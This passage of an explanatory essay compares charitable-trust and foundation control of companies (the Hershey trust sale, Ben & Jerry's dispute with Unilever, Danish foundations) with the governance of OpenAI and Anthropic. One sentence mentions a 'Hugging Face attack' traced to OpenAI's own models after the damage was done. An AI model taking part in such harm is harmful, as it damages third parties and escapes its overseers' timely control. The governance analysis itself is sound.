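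Other shareholders had no way to stop the sale, and many would have profited from it. Opposition came from employees and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, who feared that a buyer would cut jobs. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general and a candidate for governor, asked a court to block the sale, arguing that it would harm the community. In early September a judge temporarily barred the trust from going ahead. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley still offered about $12.5 billion for the company, but the trust's board voted ten to seven on September 17 to call off the sale.

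Pennsylvania then changed its law. Charitable trustees must now consider the effect on the community and notify the attorney general before they give up control of such a company.

It is hard to tell whether the intervention served the trust's mission. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that canceling the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that Hershey's shares outperformed both its industry and the wider market over the four years around the dispute, as they had consistently for decades. Both findings can be right, because buyers pay extra for control even when a company is well run. The school kept a rich endowment, but a sale would probably have given it more money and less risk.

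The OpenAI Foundation could also be tempted to sell control, since nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI. But it could diversify more easily, by selling ordinary shares and keeping its control stock. If it tried to sell control, California's attorney general would get advance notice and could go to court, as Fisher did. Anthropic's trustees don't have this reason to sell.

Fisher's intervention also shows that an attorney general may defend something other than the mission. The trust existed for the school's children, but Fisher stressed the harm to the town, whose residents could vote for him. OpenAI's agreement with California covers local interests as well as the mission, since the Foundation must give notice before either headquarters leaves the state. An attorney general might fight harder over jobs in San Francisco than over a safety decision that few voters understand.

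### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

The independent board of Ben & Jerry's got its rights from the 2000 merger agreement, which let it largely choose its own members. Unilever owned every share, controlled finances and operations, and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board. The board had no foundation's votes or public official to support it, and its only remedy if Unilever ignored its rights was to sue.

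Ben & Jerry's independent board first sued Unilever, the parent company, in July 2022 to try to stop the sale of the ice cream maker's Israeli business. A federal judge declined to block the sale while the case went on, because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December, and the sale stood.

The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by preventing Ben & Jerry's from publicly supporting Palestinian refugees and a ceasefire in Gaza. In March 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove the brand's chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the social mission, without the board consultation the agreement required. Unilever disputed the claims. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned that September after 47 years and said the brand had lost the independence Unilever had promised.

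In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum had already said that Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, no longer met the criteria for serving, citing an audit of the brand's charitable foundation. It then introduced a nine-year limit on board service, which made Mittal and two other members ineligible. Magnum called this good governance, but the board's supporters saw it as an attack on the board's independence. The conflict continued into 2026.

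If an owner can impose term limits on the board meant to restrain it, the owner can remove the most stubborn members without having to defend its position on the social mission. Term limits are otherwise an ordinary rule that many governance experts would recommend. The brand still campaigns on some issues, but Unilever and Magnum mostly got their way in the disputes that mattered most to the independent board, which had to ask a court to reverse decisions that had already taken effect.

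The closest parallel at OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee's contractual right to approve certain actions. The committee has a much stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board because it belongs to the Foundation, which can dismiss the company's directors if they break the contract. If the Foundation gave up its control stock, the committee might be able to enforce its right only by suing, and a model release could be impossible to undo by the time a judge ruled.

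### What carries over to AI companies

| Body | Power over the controlling company's board | Share of the equity |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | 77% of shareholder votes | About 28% |
| Hershey's trust, 2002 | About 77% of shareholder votes | About 31% |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | None over Unilever's or Magnum's board | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints every director | 26% in October 2025 |
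| Anthropic's Trust | Elects four of seven directors | None |

OpenAI's arrangement looks much like the older ones, since its foundation has firm control and about a quarter of the equity. Anthropic's Trust is unusual in having real voting power but no economic stake.

Danish foundation directors rarely own shares in the company either. In the companies that Hansmann and Thomsen studied, they earned about $13,000 a year on average, so people can apparently oversee a business well without a personal financial reward. But their foundations rely on the company's profits to pay for grants, which gives the directors a reason to act if the company declines. Anthropic's trustees lack that reason, so they may be slower to replace directors over poor business results. They also have less to lose by accepting a costly delay for safety. The Danish companies cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

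Their capital needs also differ greatly. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies whose cash flow can pay for much of their growth. Anthropic has taken more than $200 billion from investors. Special shares preserve the votes of its Trust and founders, just as Novo Nordisk's high-vote shares preserve its Foundation's majority. But a company that keeps needing new money has to keep investors willing to provide it, which is less of a constraint for a Danish brewer with steady profits.

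AI companies may also need to make decisions much faster than older foundation-controlled companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation installed a new board 24 days after the dispute was publicly announced, which is quick for a large company. OpenAI's staff traced the Hugging Face attack to their own models only after the damage was done. The power to replace directors is useful against leaders who perform badly for months, but it could not have stopped that attack. For sudden dangers, an appointing body has to make sure beforehand that someone inside the company can and will intervene.

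The largest gap in the evidence concerns harm to outsiders. Researchers have no large sample of foundation-owned companies that repeatedly had to choose between profit and public safety. A badly run brewery mostly hurts its owners and employees, and drug regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk's medicines are safe enough to sell. AI companies make many such safety decisions themselves. The failed savings banks are a closer comparison because a bank's risks can spread to depositors and taxpayers. Those banks are also among the weakest examples of foundation control.

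Anthropic and OpenAI are also still run by founders, whereas the founders of the Danish companies are usually long dead. Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that Danish foundation directors work hard partly because they see themselves as the founder's heirs. A trustee or foundation director who feels loyal to both a living founder and a mission may have to choose between them, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

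Danish practice suggests some changes that would work at a young company. Industrial foundations must publish annual reports, and a public authority can replace their directors for gross violations, though not for poor business decisions. Anthropic's Trust appears to have neither safeguard. Enforcement varies between countries, according to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, so supervision may not always be effective.

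The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the Carlsberg Foundation's entire board, so the directors do not choose their own successors. Anthropic or OpenAI could let a scientific academy fill one or two seats on the body that appoints directors to its board. The academy might choose people who know little about running a business, but they would not owe their seats to management or to the other trustees or foundation directors.
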